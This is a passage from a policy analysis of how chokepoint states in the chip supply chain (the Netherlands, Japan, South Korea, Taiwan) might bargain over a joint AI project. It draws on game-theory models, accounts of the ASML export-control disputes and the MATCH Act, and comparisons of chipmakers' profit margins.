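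Sharing losses is another reason to unite. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues study two cable television operators in separate markets, each negotiating with a local broadcaster. If the operators merge, they can split the loss from a failed negotiation, which can make both bolder. They can also count on income from their agreement with one broadcaster when they deal with the other. Chokepoint states could likewise promise to compensate any member that the United States punished. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says Washington might respond to a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea with licence conditions on AI processors or pressure through security ties. It recommends stockpiles and mutual commitments to withstand this, but advises the coalition against using its chip inputs as a weapon.

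A bloc can also help its members when an outsider doesn't know how much they value a deal. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* (Konrad and Cusack, 2013) models an outsider who makes final offers to two countries, knowing only that each country's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the countries decide separately, the outsider asks each for 1/2. If both deals fail whenever either country refuses, a high price is riskier for the outsider, and its best price drops to 1/3. Each country's expected gain rises from 0.125 to 0.148, although the chance that it gets a deal falls from 50% to 44%.

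In a laboratory experiment, joint bargaining also led to more failed talks, with no clear benefit for the members. In Berninghaus, Güth and Keser (1999), *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two students could each bargain with a third over how to divide 97 points, or bargain jointly over 194. One of the two was stronger because that student would receive more if the talks failed. Joint bargaining changed the stronger partner's average earnings from 44.5 to 42.1 and the weaker partner's from 41.0 to 42.1, but neither change was statistically significant. The third student's earnings fell from 84.6 to 69.8. Talks failed 23% of the time when the partners bargained jointly and 12% when they bargained separately. *Unity suggests strength* (2003), the published version, attributes the extra failures to the partners' higher ambitions. The two sums of 97 did not depend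 on each other, so the experiment did not test the paradox for complements. It does suggest that a bloc can reduce the outsider's earnings without increasing its own.

### What separate demands cost

So far, the size of the project has been fixed. But suppose each chokepoint state charges a fee on every processor the project buys, and higher fees make the project buy fewer. In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot studied a case like this, in which one monopolist sells copper and another sells zinc to makers of brass. Each sets its price without considering that a higher price reduces the other's sales. The total price ends up higher than a single owner of both metals would charge, so the buyers pay more and the sellers make less combined profit.

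*Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) gives a formula for any number of sellers. Suppose, for example, that four states each charge a fee per processor, that the fees are pure profit, and that the project would buy 100 − P processors if the fees total P. If three of the states charge F between them, the fourth earns f × (100 − F − f) from a fee of f, and it earns the most when f is half of 100 − F. When all four set their fees this way, each charges 20.

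| | Fee per state | Total fee | Processors bought | Income per state | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The states set fees separately | 20 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| The states agree on a joint fee | 12.5 | 50 | 50 | 625 | 1,250 |

Everyone does better under the joint fee, but each state is tempted to break the agreement. If three states kept charging 12.5, the fourth could raise its fee to 31.25 and earn 977, while the other three's income would fall to 391 each.

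The result is even worse if the states announce their fees one after another and can't change them. The first would charge 50, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth 6.25, and the project would buy only about six processors. The first state would earn the most, whereas in the earlier example of final cash payments it was best to sign last.

Travellers on the Rhine faced a similar problem. Between 800 and 1800, rulers collected tolls at 79 places along the river, according to Amir and Gama's *On Cournot’s theory of oligopoly with perfect complements* (2025).

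Economists disagree about how often this happens with patents. A smartphone uses thousands of patented inventions, and each patent owner may demand a royalty. When these royalties add up to an excessive total, economists call it royalty stacking. *The Complements Problem within Standard Setting* (Geradin, Layne-Farrar and Padilla, 2008) describes it as the latest form of Cournot's problem. People who worry about it point to the royalties that patent owners demand. In 2014, lawyers from Intel and the law firm WilmerHale added up the demands on a $400 smartphone and got more than $120.

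Sceptics point to the royalties phone makers actually pay, which Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Lew Zaretzki estimated at a total of about 3.4% of the average phone's price in 2016. Llobet and Padilla (2016) argue that nobody has found evidence of patent hold-up in technologies developed by modern standards bodies, such as Europe's telecommunications standards body. The two royalty figures are compatible because a published demand is often only an opening position, which phone makers bargain down or meet partly by licensing their own patents in exchange.

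Spulber (2017), in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining*, shows that separate sellers can reach the same output as a single seller of everything if they first state how much they would supply at each price and then negotiate with the buyers. Both sides of the patent dispute have money at stake. Intel is a large buyer of licences, and Spulber's 2016 draft disclosed research support from Qualcomm, which earns billions from royalties.

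For a joint AI project, the danger is therefore greatest if each government sets an export fee by law, without negotiating. Linnemer notes that voluntary price caps are enough to solve Cournot's problem, so the four states could avoid this danger by agreeing on a maximum fee, with each keeping its veto over the treaty.

### Which countries should join forces

The Netherlands and Germany supply parts of the same machine, so their contributions are complements. If both had a veto, there would be six veto players, and the pair would get 33.3 separately but only 20 as a bloc. However, Germany may have no veto because of the EU's rules on trade between its members. In that case, the Netherlands would get 20 on its own and would have to share that 20 with Germany if they formed a bloc.

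The EU as a whole could offer the Dutch more useful help by protecting them from retaliation. It is a much larger market than the Netherlands, and its public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, according to Brookings. But the EU is slow to agree. It eventually joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, but France opposed this at first. The Netherlands would probably do best to keep control of its export licences and ask the EU for help against retaliation.

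South Korea's natural partner is Micron, because together they could withhold almost all the memory the project needs. But Micron is subject to the authority of the US government, which South Korea would be bargaining against.

Japan, where Micron has some of its factories, is a more realistic partner. Suppose Japan mattered only because these factories could fully replace South Korea's. Then South Korea and Japan would get 5 each if they bargained separately and 25 as a bloc. But as long as Japan's materials are also essential, the project already fails without Japan, so merging brings the pair nothing extra. In that case, if Micron could replace 60% of the project's value, South Korea would get 8 and Japan 23 separately, for a total of 31, compared with 25 as a bloc.

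Politics would make this partnership difficult too. Brookings notes that Japan and South Korea have unresolved disputes over trust and technology transfer. It also describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which says that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The draft was aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could cover a bloc of American allies.

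Taiwan has the most to gain from staying out while others unite. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan formed a bloc without it, Taiwan's share would rise from 20% to 33.3%. The main argument for joining them is that Samsung and Japan's Rapidus might one day replace some of TSMC's output, and a bloc could prevent that. But it could not stop Intel from doing so in Arizona. These partners also could not replace American military support, so a bloc would do little to make a Taiwanese threat of an embargo more believable.

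## Can a chokepoint state credibly threaten to withhold its input?

In the five-country example, each chokepoint state gets 20 if everyone is sure failed talks would lead to an embargo, but only 4 if everyone is sure trade would continue. Most of its claim therefore depends on whether other governments believe it would stop its exports.

The standard account of such threats comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who in 2019 named the practice weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. In 2012, for instance, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between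 banks, disconnected Iranian banks.

ASML seems to offer both effects. Nobody else sells EUV machines, and the company says it can use remote telemetry to account for every one it has installed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) conclude that ASML gives Europe "great leverage". But the SWIFT case is also a warning, because although Belgium hosted the hub and EU law ordered the disconnection, much of the pressure for it came from the United States.

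### What a threat is worth

Suppose that only the Netherlands threatens the United States, and that ordinary trade with the other three countries would continue whatever happened. If talks fail and the Dutch carry out the threat, the United States loses x of the 80 it would otherwise have had. The Netherlands loses c, which includes lost sales and any American retaliation. By reaching an agreement, the two countries save x + c between them. If they split this equally, the Dutch share is

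4 − c + (x + c)/2 = 4 + (x − c)/2.

This is a simple case of a theory of threats that the mathematician John Nash published in 1953. If x is 20 and c is 10, the Dutch share rises from 4 to 9. If c is 30 instead, the share falls from 4 to −1, so the Netherlands would do better to make no threat. And if the Americans think there is only a 10% chance that the Dutch would carry out the threat, the 5-point gain in the first case shrinks to half a point.

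They have good reason to be sceptical. Once talks have failed, an embargo costs the Netherlands c and gains it nothing unless the United States comes back with a better offer. Let q be the chance that it does, and G the improvement in the offer. If the Americans would give in quickly or not at all, an embargo is worth trying only when qG is greater than (1 − q)c, or

q > c / (G + c).

With G at 5 and c at 10, the Dutch would need to be at least 67% sure that the Americans would give in.

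### The talks over ASML's older machines

The closest thing to a test of such a threat is a dispute about ASML's immersion DUV machines, the older type that China uses for its most advanced chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan Rogers interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about the dispute. Rogers previously led projects on international AI governance at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Kennedy Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26*. His post, a preview of a longer paper, does not give the number of officials he interviewed.

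IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* notes that American officials had been lobbying the Dutch government over ASML's exports to China since 2018, and had already secured the restrictions they wanted on EUV machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and urged its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, because "the Americans need us too".

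In January 2023 President Biden raised export controls on chipmaking machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither government published. In June the Netherlands began to require export licences for immersion machines that can align one layer of a chip over another to within 1.5 nanometres, which covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models.

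In September, however, the Dutch government licensed ASML to keep shipping these machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

A foreign product going to China normally falls under American export law only if American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. In October 2023 the United States cut that threshold to zero for somewhat less precise immersion machines, with an alignment error of 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer planned to make advanced chips. A single American component was then enough to bring such a machine under American export law.

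Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, about the shipments in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink too. In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the three advanced models. In September 2024 it adopted its own rule on the less precise machines, and the United States then stopped applying the American rule to them. In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines that a buyer in a third country might re-export.

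### How much leverage the Dutch had

Rogers finds some evidence of Dutch influence. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American companies, above all Lam Research, and addressed an old Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the commerce official in charge of export controls, publicly called the controls a "down payment", and a former official told Rogers they were a "bet" on winning Dutch agreement quickly. The Dutch also got five months between the deal and their own rules, and then several more months of sales. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped them in one way, because they could tell China that Washington had left them no choice.

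The same events can also be read as much weaker evidence of Dutch leverage. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected this to slow China down. Both sides had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a late concession. The Dutch also withdrew the licences soon after the Americans noticed how many machines ASML was shipping.

The strongest evidence concerns why the United States didn't at first apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML's immersion machines, although it could have. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". When Rogers asked why the administration hadn't used it, the main answer was that Biden wanted to work with allies, not coerce them. Several officials thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder or faster. Some had worried that allied companies would redesign their products without American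 parts, but no former US official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

These are recollections, and officials whose side got what it wanted may overstate how freely they could act. The Dutch never threatened to stop EUV exports, so the talks don't show how Washington would have reacted to such a threat. The worry about redesigned products also concerned something ASML might do, even if nobody called it retaliation. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) notes that states with a hub generally resist their customers' attempts to find alternatives. Still, if the possibility of a Dutch embargo had mattered much in 2022 or 2023, someone would probably have remembered it. The interviews suggest that p, the probability of an embargo, was close to zero at the stakes of those years.

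### Three conditions

Rogers concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

- It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- The leading power would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would.
- The middle power can withstand the leading power's escalation for as long as necessary.

The Netherlands meets the first condition with EUV. The second, that x be greater than c, is easier to meet than it sounds. Once American companies began to suffer from a lack of new machines and spare parts, they could easily lose more in a year than ASML's entire annual revenue.

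The Dutch position is weakest on the third. ASML gets its light source from San Diego, has its largest research site outside Europe in Connecticut, develops inspection tools in San Jose, and makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the United States cut off the light source, the Netherlands would lose far more than the sales it had chosen to stop, even without American tariffs or pressure over defence. One of Rogers' interviewees said it was hard to see the Dutch winning such an exchange.

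China has also recently tested how long the Netherlands can withstand pressure. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. The chips cost very little, but European carmakers needed them and began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

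To withhold an input, a government also needs the cooperation of the company that makes it. In 2023 the Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML was selling to China. Asking ASML to cut off its best customers would be far harsher than asking it to limit its Chinese business. guywj adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that such pressure could deter people from founding companies in the country.

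### The MATCH Act

The dispute over immersion machines resumed in 2026. In April, American legislators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to align their rules on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China with American ones. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*). The Biden administration had treated this step as optional.

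ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a complete ban on servicing machines there could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17% (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). JP Morgan puts the likely loss at 10% of 2028 revenue (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). Complying with such a ban could also provoke China, which has its own law against obeying foreign sanctions. The Netherlands is caught between its main security partner and one of its main trading partners (Grimberg, *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition*, 2026).

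In November the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but added that the cabinet was preparing for the US bill to curb ASML sales to pass (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He did not threaten to restrict the supply of EUV machines. The government has mainly responded by sending ministers to Washington, and it joined Pax Silica during the dispute. Tech Policy Press interprets the decision to lobby rather than apply pressure as a sign that the US has the leverage.

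Lobbying may have had some effect on the MATCH Act. Legislators want to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then negotiators had softened the ban on servicing to a requirement that ASML get American permission. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has since said the act is still too broad and may have to wait until next year. Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf to make the Dutch case in Washington on 9 and 10 December. New text of the defence bill tightens restrictions on chip exports to China, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (RIA Novosti, 2026), but chipmaking machines are covered by separate proposals, so the new text doesn't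 settle whether the MATCH Act will pass. Congress had not passed it as of 9 December.

The dispute also indicates roughly how fast a Dutch embargo on servicing would take effect. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It also reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. An AI project that took a Dutch threat seriously could stockpile EUV machines too, if ASML had enough to sell.

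### A threat that moved Washington

China has had much more success. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory equipment. Akimitsu observes that a country with a near-monopoly like this exercises its power through export licences rather than prices.

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials processed applications slowly, without announcing a ban, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts. In June, each government gave up its restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same.

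On 9 October China went further and claimed control over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value, much as the United States does with its own technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods. It also suspended for a year a new rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, although American officials had long insisted that they would not bargain over export controls.

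Japan got much less from its controls on chip chemicals. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour during the Second World War. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of photoresist, a plastic film for displays, and hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. Japan cited security concerns and denied that it was retaliating for the court rulings, but few South Koreans believed this. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to pay the victims from a domestic fund. The proposal was close to what Japan wanted, but it came after nearly four years and a change of government in Seoul, so the controls may have contributed little to it.

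| | China's rare-earth controls, 2025 | Japan's chemical controls, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter lost | Part of a trade worth a few billion dollars a year, plus several months of American counter-restrictions | Most of its hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea, plus sales of beer, cars and holidays to a consumer boycott |
| What the buyers lost | Production at some car plants, including a week at a Ford factory in Chicago | Very little production, since Japan approved its first photoresist shipment within weeks |
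| How the buyers adapted | The Pentagon put $400 million into the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years | South Korean firms made more hydrogen fluoride, and Samsung bought photoresist from a Belgian plant part-owned by JSR |

South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. Its dependence on Japanese photoresist fell much less, so an exporter does not always lose its market, even after a very public threat. China's rare earths are a longer-running example. China cut shipments to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by financing the Australian miner Lynas, and China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. But in 2025 China could still disrupt factories around the world.

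China's threat worked partly because the exports at stake were worth only a few billion dollars, a trivial amount for its economy. That kept c low until the United States retaliated, and China could bear the retaliation. Magnets also go into every new car, and carmakers hold only limited stocks, so x grew large within weeks.

Threats to withhold some AI chip inputs are much more credible than others. An embargo on HBM would be very expensive for South Korea. Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK hynix sold $16.3 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Withholding ASML's EUV machines would also be expensive, and customers could keep using the ones they have for some time. Japan's mask blanks, photoresist and packaging film bring in far less money, and factories use them up, so an embargo would take effect quickly. If lost sales and speed were all that mattered, Japan would have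 the most credible threat of the four countries. South Korea would have trouble making an equally credible one, even though its embargo would affect chipmakers just as quickly.

### Allies that need protection

Retaliation matters more than lost sales, and all four countries depend on the United States for their security, Taiwan most of all. A 1979 US law provides for arms sales to Taiwan, but no treaty obliges the United States to fight for it, so its protection depends on the sitting president's goodwill. For a Taiwanese government, c would include a higher risk of invasion. An embargo might therefore seem too dangerous to try, even if it would destroy most of the 80 that the United States would otherwise keep.

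Taiwan has openly used chips as a threat, but against a country that could do it little harm. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of Pretoria. It suspended them two days later, when South Africa offered talks. The United States tends to put pressure on Taiwan instead. That same month Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, argued that the United States should make half of the chips it needs at home, and presented this as a condition for being able to defend Taiwan. Taiwan refused the 50–50 split, but its companies have continued to invest heavily in American factories.

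Taiwan has a form of leverage that requires no threat. A Chinese invasion or blockade would cut off the supply of chips regardless of what Taiwan wanted, which gives the United States a reason to prevent one. But the same risk is also a reason to build replacement chip plants in Arizona, and as these grow, Taiwan loses some of its protection and bargaining power.

South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and Japan about 55,000. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that South Korea's industrial strength gives it leverage over both the United States and China, while its dependence on both leaves it open to coercion. South Korea is also exposed through its companies' factories in China. Samsung and SK hynix make a large part of their memory there and need American permission to bring in equipment. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would withdraw their standing permission,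 leaving both companies dependent on new approvals. An American president could respond to a South Korean embargo by refusing those approvals, without threatening to withdraw troops.

### If advanced AI seems close

None of these disputes had stakes as high as some people expect from AI. A newsletter article from Forethought, which also published MacAskill's proposal, describes a future in which American companies build superintelligence and the United States produces, for example, 99% of the world's output. In an interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment asks whether a country without access to frontier AI could still be considered sovereign.

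A government that took this seriously would see far more to gain from an embargo. In the earlier calculation, the Netherlands had to be 67% sure that the Americans would give in, because it stood to gain 5 if they did and lose 10 if they didn't. If a place in the project were worth 40 to it, the threshold would fall to 10/(40 + 10), or 20%. The Americans can make the same calculation, so they would have more reason to believe the threat. Nobody worried about Dutch retaliation in 2023, but the issue then was a few billion euros of sales to China, so that is weak evidence about a dispute over a place in the project.

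But the argument assumes that c stays at 10 while G rises. If both became eight times as large, G would be 40 and c would be 80, and the threshold would be 67% again. There is some reason to expect c to rise too, because the American ability to cut others off from AI becomes more valuable as AI does. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country whose hospitals and ministries relied on American AI would have to consider the risk of a similar directive before it stopped exporting mask blanks.

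Timing also matters, most of all for the Netherlands, because EUV machines that are already installed would weaken its embargo in a short race. Leicht thinks middle powers may have only a few years to act, according to Danny Buerkli's podcast. A government that threatened an embargo today would have trouble convincing anyone it was serious, but if it waited until advanced AI was obviously near, its input might no longer matter.

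The rivalry with China also gives chokepoint states leverage, but it can make their threats less credible. Forethought advises middle powers to use the fact that the United States needs them to beat China. An embargo would slow the United States in that race, so a Dutch or Japanese government that feared Chinese superintelligence more than American dominance would be threatening to bring about the outcome it liked least, and Washington would know this. The threat would be more credible from a government that feared the two outcomes about equally, or that thought both countries were moving dangerously fast and would welcome a delay.

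Even a successful threat might win only a promise to share. Once the United States had enough chips and a decisive lead, it could stop sharing, because the chokepoint state's leverage would last only as long as the project needed new machines or memory. The chokepoint state would therefore want computing power on its own soil while its partners still needed its input.

All this favours smaller threats. Suppose that the United States would lose 60 and the Netherlands 40 from a total Dutch embargo, and that the Americans put the chance of an embargo at 5%. By the earlier formula, the threat adds half a point to the Dutch share. With slower licences and service visits, the United States might lose only 6 and the Netherlands 1. If everyone were sure the Dutch would do this, the threat would add 2.5 points, five times as much. China's officials did something similar in April 2025 when they let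 applications to export magnets pile up.

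## How much do the chip companies already collect through prices?

South Korea's SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on sales of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its operating margin, the share of sales left after the costs of running the business, was 80%. SK hynix collected this money by charging high prices, not through a treaty, so company profits indicate who captures the gains from AI hardware before any government starts bargaining.

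Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in one quarter on sales of 147.1 trillion, a margin of about 72%, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. Samsung gives no separate profit for memory, but memory accounted for 96% of the division's sales, so its margin is probably similar. TSMC kept 58.7% of its $46.7 billion in third-quarter sales as profit, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

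ASML's operating margin has to be estimated from its gross margin, which deducts only production costs. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the gross margin as 57.5%. A year earlier, ASML (2025) reported a gross margin of 51.6% on sales of €7.5 billion, and RTTNews put its operating income at €2.47 billion, so research and overheads cost about €1.4 billion that quarter. If those costs have not changed much, ASML's quarterly operating profit is now about €5.3 billion, or 45% of its €11.7 billion in sales.

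The table compares these margins with those of a year earlier. SK hynix's margin was 47% then, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*. For Tokyo Electron and Nvidia, the table gives only the earlier year's margins, and Nvidia's is for the quarter that ended in October.

| Company | Main rivals | Operating margin, third quarter of 2025 | Operating margin, third quarter of 2026 |
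|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Samsung, Micron | 47% | 80% |
| Samsung (chip division) | SK hynix, Micron | 21% | 72% |
| TSMC | Samsung, Intel | 51% | 59% |
| ASML | none in EUV | 33% | about 45% |
| Tokyo Electron | few in coating tools | 25% | – |
| Nvidia | AMD, Google's own chips | 63% | – |

In 2025, the American company Nvidia made an operating profit of $36 billion, slightly more than the other five companies combined. A year later, SK hynix alone made far more than $36 billion in a quarter.

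### Why the monopolist earns less

ASML has a monopoly and SK hynix does not, yet SK hynix keeps almost twice as much of each sale.

Some of the gap between ASML's and SK hynix's margins arises because margins measure profit as a share of all sales, including money that goes to suppliers. If suppliers' 80% share of ASML's bill of materials also holds for its production costs, about €4 billion of the quarter's sales went to ZEISS, TRUMPF and other suppliers, and ASML kept 69% of the rest as profit. But the same correction would raise SK hynix's margin to 95%, so most of the gap would remain.

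A shortage of memory explains much more. SK hynix's sales rose by 80 trillion won from a year earlier and its costs by only 8 trillion, so nine-tenths of the extra revenue was profit. MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026) reports that SK hynix's average price for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose by more than a quarter in three months. It also cites an analyst who says chipmakers now wait one to two years for new equipment, which limits how fast they can expand.

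Memory makers undercut one another in a glut, but in a shortage none of them has spare output to sell, so competition no longer holds prices down. Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit* reports that SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and made a profit of 7 trillion a year later. ASML's operating margin was about a third in both quarters. Its monopoly protected it in the bad year but did not make it as profitable as the memory makers in the good one.

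However, ASML is short of capacity too. It expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028, and has responded mainly by planning to build more machines. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. RTÉ reports that ASML expected to ship 60 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027. ASML agrees the price of a machine long before delivery, whereas memory makers have traditionally renegotiated many of their prices every quarter. Some of the increase in ASML's prices may therefore be still to come.

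ASML's customers could afford to pay more. Samsung's chip division, SK hynix and TSMC together made about $170 billion in operating profit in the quarter. If ASML had doubled all its prices and these three had paid the whole increase, it would have cost them less than a tenth of that profit.

There are several possible reasons why ASML doesn't try this:

- **It depends on a few customers for decades.** They plan their factories around ASML's machines, and ASML plans its own factories around their forecasts. A sudden price rise would damage this cooperation. In 2024 ASML told investors to expect a gross margin of 56–60% in 2030, a target that also appears in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. It has now reached that range four years early, but it has not gone beyond it.
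- **High prices would encourage substitutes.** ASML would bear the whole cost of this, while a memory maker shares it with its rivals. But a rival to ASML would need about ten years, and CXMT is already entering the HBM market. If fear of substitutes were the main reason for restraint, one would expect the memory makers to show some as well.
- **Customers helped to pay for EUV.** In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research over five years, and bought 23% of its shares for another €3.85 billion. They may have expected reasonable prices in return. But they have since sold those shares, and ASML now spends about as much on research in four months as they contributed in five years.

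The first reason seems the strongest, though the evidence for it is indirect. Like SK hynix, TSMC dominates its market and has more orders than it can fill, but its operating margin rose by only 8 percentage points in a year when SK hynix's rose by 33. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that TSMC's gross margin fell from the previous quarter because it was shipping more of its new 2-nanometre chips.

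### Prices and vetoes give different rankings

South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung's chip division earn roughly four-fifths of the four companies' combined operating profit, Taiwan's TSMC about a sixth, and the Netherlands' ASML less than a twentieth. The earlier estimates based on replacement delays mostly rank these countries in the opposite order, with the Netherlands first and South Korea last.

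The two rankings measure different things. A market price reflects what buyers will pay for a little more of something, not what they would lose if they had none. Memory is very expensive in 2026 because demand from data centres exceeds what factories can make. We can infer little from that price about how long the world would need to replace South Korea's output.

Most of the Korean profit comes from products other than HBM, the input that gives South Korea its strongest claim. Bernstein estimates that HBM made up only about 9% of the two companies' memory sales in the quarter. The rest was mainly ordinary server memory and flash storage, whose prices rose because AI data centres need those too. South Korea could lose much of this income in the next glut and still control as much of the HBM supply.

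### Selling 2028's memory in 2026

SK hynix has already given up some of its future bargaining power by signing long-term agreements. Nam reports that it has signed them with 14 large cloud companies, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that the memory industry's cycle of boom and bust is, for now, giving way to a more contract-based business.

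Suppose a memory chip costs 20 to make. Next year it will sell for 150 if the shortage gets worse or 40 if new factories create a glut, and the two are equally likely. A company that waits makes a profit of 130 or 20, which averages 75. If it signs a contract today at 90, it makes 70 whatever happens. It gives up 5 on average but can borrow and build without worrying about a glut. The buyer pays 5 less on average and knows it will get its chips.

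Samsung expects AI demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). If Samsung is right, companies that fixed their prices in 2026 to gain certainty will have sold too cheaply.

These contracts also limit what South Korea could bring to a joint AI project. If the project were founded in 2027, half of SK hynix's output would already be promised to buyers. Some of those buyers would probably be the same American companies that ran the project's data centres. In that case, the project would have its memory at an agreed price before negotiations with South Korea began, and SK hynix could not ask for more until at least 2029.

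The 14 buyers are protected against SK hynix, but the South Korean government could still block deliveries. A company cannot sign away the state's right to refuse an export licence, and supply contracts commonly excuse a seller whose government forbids delivery. An embargo would be more expensive, though, because it would put several years of guaranteed sales at risk instead of one quarter's.

ASML's customers want similar certainty. Some have begun to discuss orders for 2029 and even 2030, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026).

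### What reaches the treasury

When a government says its country deserves a share of AI's gains, it usually doesn't mean only its companies' shareholders. In 2025 foreign investors owned about half of Samsung, slightly more than half of SK hynix and over 70% of TSMC. The Dutch government owns no part of ASML, whose largest shareholders include the American fund managers Capital Group and BlackRock.

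Taiwan's government owns about 6.4% of TSMC through its National Development Fund, which is what remains of the stake it took when the company was founded in 1987. That gives it a claim on about NT$49 billion of TSMC's NT$763 billion third-quarter net profit, although TSMC reinvests most of its profit. South Korea's National Pension Service holds around 7% of both Samsung and SK hynix, but it invests for future pensioners, and the finance ministry can't spend its returns.

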